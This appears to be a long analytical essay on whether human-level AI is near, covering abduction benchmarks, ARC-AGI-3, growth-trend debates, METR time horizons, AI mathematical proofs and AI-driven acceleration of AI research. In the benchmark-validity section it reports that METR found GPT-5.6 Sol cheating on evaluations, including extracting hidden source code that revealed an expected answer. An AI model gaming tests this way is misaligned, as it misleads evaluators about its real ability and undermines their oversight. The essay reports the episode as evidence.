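In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same suspect every time. That was sensible when the first guess was correct, but the published scores imply that about 326 of the 400 first guesses were wrong, and the models ended up correcting only seven of those, or 2%. Accuracy barely improved with more evidence. Gemini-3.8-Flash went from 40% correct after the first instalment to 44% after the last, GPT-5.6-Luna went from 24% to 30%, and the other six models' final scores were the same as their first.

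The result is good evidence that these models stick to their first guess in this set-up, but much weaker evidence about what language models can do at their best. In this task and all the interactive ones, the researchers switched off the models' native reasoning, the private working that a model does before it answers, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, where the lowest setting was minimal. They also ran each case only once. And a model that had never come across a hacking group couldn't suspect it, however much it reflected.

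### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, come closer to the kind of test Larson's argument requires, because their designers try to make every puzzle new to the solver. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid.

In the 2025 contest for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best entry scored 24%, although at least two untrained people had solved each task, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports. In December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on puzzles the organisers had kept hidden, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't use the largest commercial models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that even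 when the puzzles are hidden, developers can overfit to a fixed style of puzzle by training on large amounts of similar material.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to press buttons, see what happens, and guess the rules and even the goal. This is abduction in Larson's everyday sense, with experiments added. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The benchmark's designers attributed the gap between models and people partly to the models' weakness in revising hypotheses, which also appeared in the cyberattack cases.

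The gap lasted about six months. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress its long history. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the organisation's standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

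ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, which also let ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. But the second score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their own thoughts between moves. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with that help and 70.3% without it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%.

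The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, so blind trial and error lowers it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. In a separate test where it could also write and run code, it played a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed.

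*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which follows the abductive cycle almost literally. The system uses short bursts of moves to test its hypotheses about a game, and records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files that it consults later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using a language model that anyone can download and no training on the test games.

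These results refute the claim that systems trained on data can never infer explanations for things they have not seen. They also suggest that not all language models show the stubbornness seen in *AbductionBench*. The missing reasoning does not seem to explain that stubbornness entirely, because GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the games even with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as the software preserved its state between moves. A stronger model, or a task that gives clearer feedback, may explain more of the difference.

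The games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a player who guesses wrongly soon finds out. ARC Prize says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that beating them is not proof of AGI. A doctor with a puzzling patient may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, and a historian can't rerun the French Revolution to test a theory of its causes. Scientists sometimes have to invent the concepts in which an explanation is stated, as Copernicus's successors did with gravity. Sood and colleagues found in 2025 that neither philosophers nor programmers had a good account of how to produce such creative hypotheses. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, but a conjecture specifies exactly what to prove. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones.

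The tests don't establish that AI can form hypotheses as well as people in every field, but Larson's argument is now harder to defend. In 2021 he could point to ordinary sentences that machines failed to interpret. A defender now has to point to harder, less well-defined tasks and explain why they require a different kind of inference rather than more of the same kind.

### Whether models only imitate abduction

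These scores are all compatible with the view of Floridi and colleagues that the models only imitate abduction. The survey makes the milder point that most benchmarks record only the final answer, so they can't distinguish a model that constructs an explanation from one that has become good at picking likely answers.

If "imitation" means that a model lacks real understanding however well it performs, no test score could refute the claim. Like Searle's objection, the claim then has no bearing on whether human-level AI will arrive. But if "imitation" means that models reuse explanations they have already seen, the claim implies that they will fail on cases that are new enough, which researchers can test in several ways.

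One test is to change a single clue, as the Winograd twins did. In the wet-street story, a dry sidewalk suggests the road-washing tanker, while a wet sidewalk suggests rain. A system that repeats the most common explanation will answer "rain" both times, but one that weighs the evidence will change its answer. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues recommend building matched cases of this kind, which differ in only one respect.

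Another is to test what the hypothesis predicts. He and colleagues held back up to four observations in each puzzle and checked which of the consistent hypotheses also fitted those. Fewer did as the number of held-back observations rose, but a substantial fraction fitted all four. An explanation that merely sounded right would have been unlikely to fit them all.

Researchers can also let the system choose what to observe next. Someone with two rival hypotheses will look for a case that distinguishes them, as the number 20 does in the digit puzzle. The evidence on whether language models do this is mixed. In *AbductionBench*'s interactive tasks, the share of Gemini-3.8-Flash's questions and tests that were relevant to the right answer fell from 52% at the start to 25% later, partly because only the harder cases lasted that long. But GPT-6 Astra used few moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which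 suggests that it knew what it was looking for, because otherwise it would have wasted far more.

The most direct test would be to examine the network's internal activity, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. If a model really compares rain with the tanker, researchers should be able to find activity that represents each one. Suppressing the activity that represents the tanker should then change both the model's answer and any predictions it makes from that answer. According to Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, researchers still don't know which parts of a network generate hypotheses, which parts evaluate them, or how a model represents competing hypotheses.

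## Extrapolation from trends in computing and benchmark scores

Many people who expect human-level AI rely on how fast test scores and other measures of progress are rising. They plot a measure, such as computing speed per dollar or the length of task that AI can complete, and find that it has grown by about the same percentage every year. They then extend the line to a level they associate with human ability and read off a date. This forecast may be a good one, but it becomes a claim of inevitability when they assume the trend will continue whatever anyone does.

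Fisher and Severini recount how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from a trend in the early twentieth century. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and later applied it to thought itself. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but by then few people used coal extraction to measure progress.

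### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known modern form. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technology as an evolutionary process that builds on its own results. Engineers use today's tools to make better tools, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up progress further.

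Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. In 2001 he expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019. But he argues that when one method reaches its limit, engineers switch to another and growth continues. He has called the result a cascade of "S-curves". Each curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off, but together they add up to an exponential.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five methods in turn: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, describes only the fifth method,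 so Kurzweil's law could continue to hold after Moore's law ends.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats this trend as proof that the Singularity, his name for a rupture in history caused by extremely fast technological change, is "not just likely but inevitable". The chart is too little evidence for that, because it covers only four changes of method in one industry and doesn't guarantee a fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that the airspeed record followed the same pattern, rising through three or four generations of technology, but then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. A new method has always arrived in computing so far, partly because customers kept paying for faster computers.

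### Modis's reply

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that growth always levels off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural process that looks exponential is really the early part of a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve. In logistic growth, the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely at first, then more slowly as the grass runs short. The formula is

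*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness.

Modis also responds to the cascade, arguing that a series of small S-curves forms one large S-curve, which levels off too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, after which almost none were left to find. Kurzweil agrees that growth must end eventually, but he expects this to happen long after the Singularity. They therefore disagree mainly about how high growth can go before it levels off.

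Modis tries to estimate how high the ceiling is. He argues that a trend can't seriously affect society until it has covered roughly a tenth of the distance to its ceiling, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height can still easily be eaten by rabbits. In his three examples, growth began to look explosive at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. By this reasoning, a trend that is already changing society has at most a fourteenfold rise left.

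This rule seems to be wrong, because a technology's importance to people has no fixed relation to how much further it can improve. Computer chips had clearly changed society by 1990, when the best ones held about a million transistors, and by 2022 the best held more than 100,000 times as many.

Modis's own forecasts also show how hard it is to spot a ceiling. In the same chapter, he wrote that US internet use had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but it later passed 90%. He allowed for new S-curves to begin after a lull, but if a forecaster can explain every broken ceiling as the start of a new curve, the theory is little help in predicting when growth will stop.

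In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis claims some success. He says an exponential trend would have produced milestones of "cosmic" importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and he thinks it could be a cluster of achievements that includes AI. But his claim depends on what he counts as a milestone. Someone who counted the smartphone or modern machine learning would get a different result.

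### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double at nearly the same rate. One grows exponentially, and the other two grow logistically, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

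After three doubling times, the exponential has reached 8 and the lowest curve about 7.5, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After six, the values are 64 and about 39, and the difference is obvious, but by then the lowest curve is more than a third of the way to its ceiling.

The claim that every exponential becomes an S-curve is an argument against human-level AI only if there is reason to think the curve will level off below that point. If human-level AI corresponded to 50 on this scale, the exponential would reach it after 5.6 doubling times, and the lowest S-curve would reach it one doubling time later. If it corresponded to 150, the lowest S-curve would never reach it.

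### Scaling laws

Kurzweil's chart measures computing speed, which is not the same as intelligence. Scaling laws provide part of the connection. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next word in a text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power. One common form of the law is

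*L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. *E* is the loss that would remain however much computing power developers used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate the constants *E*, *a* and *b* from small, cheap models and can then forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

If *b* is 0.15, for example, ten times the computing power removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. Halving the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times the computing power, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. Steady progress along the curve therefore requires computing power to grow exponentially.

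A scaling law relates loss to computing power, not to time, so using one to forecast a date also requires an assumption about how fast computing power will grow. Scaling laws also don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. A developer could forecast a model's loss to several decimal places without knowing whether the model could plan a research project. Nobody fully understands why scaling laws hold, so it is hard to rule out that they will stop holding.

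### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt them. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In METR's original version, the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes people time *t* follows the curve

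log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

with α and β fitted separately for each system. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system can run. AI systems typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A system can also fail tasks below its horizon and complete tasks above it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

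In METR's first dataset, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Later systems improved faster. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, and its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

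Estimates for individual systems have wide error bars. Earlier in 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. One reason is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate how long the others take.

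The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

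On an exponential trend, an error in the level matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true time horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, AI is 1.2 doublings behind that estimate, or a little over four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at that rate but more than three years if each doubling took seven months.

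A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress each time, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth represented less progress than it appeared to on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

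Others have tried to estimate the ceiling on AI capabilities. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data. It proposes that the basic abilities of language models had already levelled off, and that progress continued because developers then trained models to reason. METR thinks an S-curve is a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, as the worked example above suggests. Astral Codex Ten mocks a Wharton team's early-2026 paper of this kind, whose forecast proved wrong when the next model was released.

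The paper's explanation of recent progress is still plausible. It describes a small version of Kurzweil's cascade, in which reasoning took over from plain scaling. That shift is good evidence that a new method can arrive in time, but not that another will arrive when gains from reasoning run out.

### Limits on power, chips, data and money

AI progress has depended on people continually increasing its inputs. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters who model these inputs in detail expect developers can keep scaling them up at the current rate for another few years. This fits Genewein and colleagues' view that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. Both estimates are rough, but neither supports assuming that the inputs can keep growing at this rate for decades.

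The clearest limit on these trends is money. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and developers triple their spending every year, the largest run will cost $243 billion after five years and $59 trillion after ten, which is roughly half of what the world produces in a year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let developers do more with each dollar, and faster economic growth would provide more dollars, but spending still could not keep tripling for long.

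Shortages of power and chips are more likely to slow progress than to end it, because companies can wait for new power stations and chip factories to be built. On a chart of ability against time, such a wait would look like a plateau, and treating that plateau as a permanent limit would repeat Modis's mistake about the internet.

Building more factories can increase the supply of chips, but not the supply of human writing to train on. Developers have responded by using machine-generated training data and reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers keep getting past "data walls" in this way, and that nobody knows how long they can continue.

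Reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress temporarily. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the faster doubling would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, the computing power for reinforcement learning rises fiftyfold even if the total stays the same. After that, the share can at most double. The argument is sound, but the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

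Progress could also speed up if AI contributes more to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that this was already happening. However, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit this acceleration.

### Whether benchmark scores measure ability

A rising score is evidence of progress towards human-level AI only if it reflects a rising ability. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue on theoretical grounds that human-level AI is impossible, think many scores don't. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80%.

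In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because of contamination, meaning that the problems and their solutions had been online and ended up in the training data.

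Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the scores significantly reflected the models' training data and the quirks of the tests. They add that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination, while comparable models scored over 70% on the old one. They acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder. They see the episode as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

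The audit is good evidence against relying on that benchmark, but the 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones a strong model kept failing. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Of the two faults the audit found, contamination inflates models' scores, while tests that reject working solutions lower them.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

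Neither fault can explain all the progress. AI systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so the answers could not have leaked. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is one example, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games is also hard to attribute to memorization, since each game was meant to be new to the player. Contamination is a good reason to distrust a particular score on an old public test, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI has improved.

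A more serious doubt is that benchmarks tend to consist of the tasks on which AI is likely to improve fastest, because reinforcement learning and automated testing both work best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

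Tests on ordinary work support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

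If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put them only about a year and a half behind horizons on benchmarks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they are a better guide to real work than a line through benchmark scores. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI from METR's chart has to explain why the gap will close.

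### What a trend can support

A trend supports a conditional forecast that a measure will reach a certain level by about a certain date if the trend's causes persist. Fisher and Severini credit Nick Bostrom with forecasting in 2009 that technology would probably transform humanity if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. He considered both conditions likely but not guaranteed. Vernor Vinge had gone much further in 1983, arguing that people could be surer of the Singularity than of the technical processes that would produce it. But forecasting the outcome seems to require understanding those processes. A doctor who knows how many people can still be infected can forecast the end of an epidemic, whereas someone who has only the chart of cases can't tell when growth will slow.

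For people who know nothing about the causes of a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, it has lasted seven years. In one simple version of the rule, the chance that it lasts at least *n* more years is 7 ÷ (7 + *n*). The chance is 78% for two more years, 50% for seven and 23% for the 24 years to 2050. It falls towards zero over longer periods, so the rule implies that the trend will eventually end, even though it favours extrapolation.

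But the trend would have to last only 20 more months for METR's horizon to reach a working year, and by the same rule it has about an 81% chance of lasting that long. An AI system that could do a year's worth of well-defined programming might still fall short of human-level AI, because programming is only one kind of work. It would still be remarkable, and an 81% chance is high enough that governments and companies should prepare for it.

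None of these calculations can show what would happen if people decided to stop developing AI. METR's chart covers only a period when companies were spending more and more on AI, and investors or governments could end that growth in spending.

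## AI systems doing research, and the step to superintelligence

New research by an AI system is better evidence of its ability than most benchmark scores, because the answers cannot have been in its training data. It also bears directly on superintelligence, because Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines become better than people at one kind of research, the design of machines.

### Mathematics

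On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A formula estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it, and every step passed.

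According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. So the proof isn't evidence that Claude could have managed alone. But the pace is striking. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. It did improve a related result, raising the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Those zeros determine the error in the prime-counting formula, and by October an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets a looser limit on that error. Human experts have since unpacked that proof,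 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof of the full hypothesis followed a month after the quasi-Riemann proof, without a conventional paper to explain it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. An outside force may act on the fluid, but according to Quanta Magazine it must be mathematically smooth, which rules out winning the prize with a contrived, jagged force. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blowup can happen. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A single agent would need about a century of nonstop work to match those hours.

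The origin of OpenAI's proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that OpenAI has denied all such allegations. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach that the agents carried out, which would make the result weaker evidence that AI can set its own direction. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, released a stronger result in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

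Results on famous problems are a biased sample, because companies announce successes and rarely mention failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more informative because it lets us estimate the failure rate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. "Progress" can mean much less than a solution, and the papers contained mistakes. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, so OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised fourteen others. Still, 9% is a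 very high rate for problems that mathematicians had left open, and no mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 of them.

On some problems, AI systems have surpassed the whole mathematics profession, sometimes with a mathematician's help. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is outdoing what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to that standard for a single problem, since mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years, though not as one coordinated team. The result falls short on breadth and on reliability, since the model made no progress on 91% of the problems in the October batch.

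Genewein and colleagues report that, in other fields, AI systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In both cases a computer can check much of the work, for example by running an attack that exploits the flaw or by running the translated program. AI systems are weaker at tasks where a computer can't check the work this way.

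### Forecasting and judgement

Forecasting is harder to check than mathematics, because the answer arrives weeks or months later. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before.

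The best bots are about as good as professionals at this kind of forecasting question, but not clearly better. They caught up in about a year, which counts against the idea that AI improves only on tasks with instant feedback. They may have improved this quickly because developers can train and test them on a long record of past questions with known answers.

Research judgement has no such record, which may be why models did so badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. It may take a year to find out that the choice was poor, and even then nobody knows what the alternative would have produced.

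### How much AI research AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. AI systems have taken over much more of the engineering than of the research.

OpenAI published its measurements in two posts. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) said that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that an AI classifier judged successful, and agents did very little high-level planning.

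OpenAI published the second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex inference coding, which is writing the software that runs a finished model.

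The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate rather than from better agents.

Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, delegating the task saves 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 hours on average, or about 11 minutes. At 46% it saves about 53 minutes. This may help explain why use of agents grew so fast. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October that had risen to $2,400.

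OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Larson objected that nobody had seen a machine improve itself and the improved machine then improve itself again. OpenAI describes a partial, supervised version of the first of these steps.

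In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised, and the estimate weights each task by the time it would take a person. One weakness is that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the figure is right, Anthropic would not necessarily make progress 26% faster, because the remaining work might limit the overall pace.

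### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The only outside measurement comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

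METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

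Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the chart also includes models that Anthropic has kept for its own use.

METR's very uncertain guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. But progress can also speed up without AI doing research. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 too. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since Claude led less than 1% of the work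 as late as February 2026.

Readers cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, so the main conclusion is METR's own, but anyone who accepts the 80% figure is mostly trusting METR's judgement.

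A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also called it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, though it cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

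According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

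Progress in AI comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Software research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Without extra computing power for experiments, tripling output therefore requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times the labour, then raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

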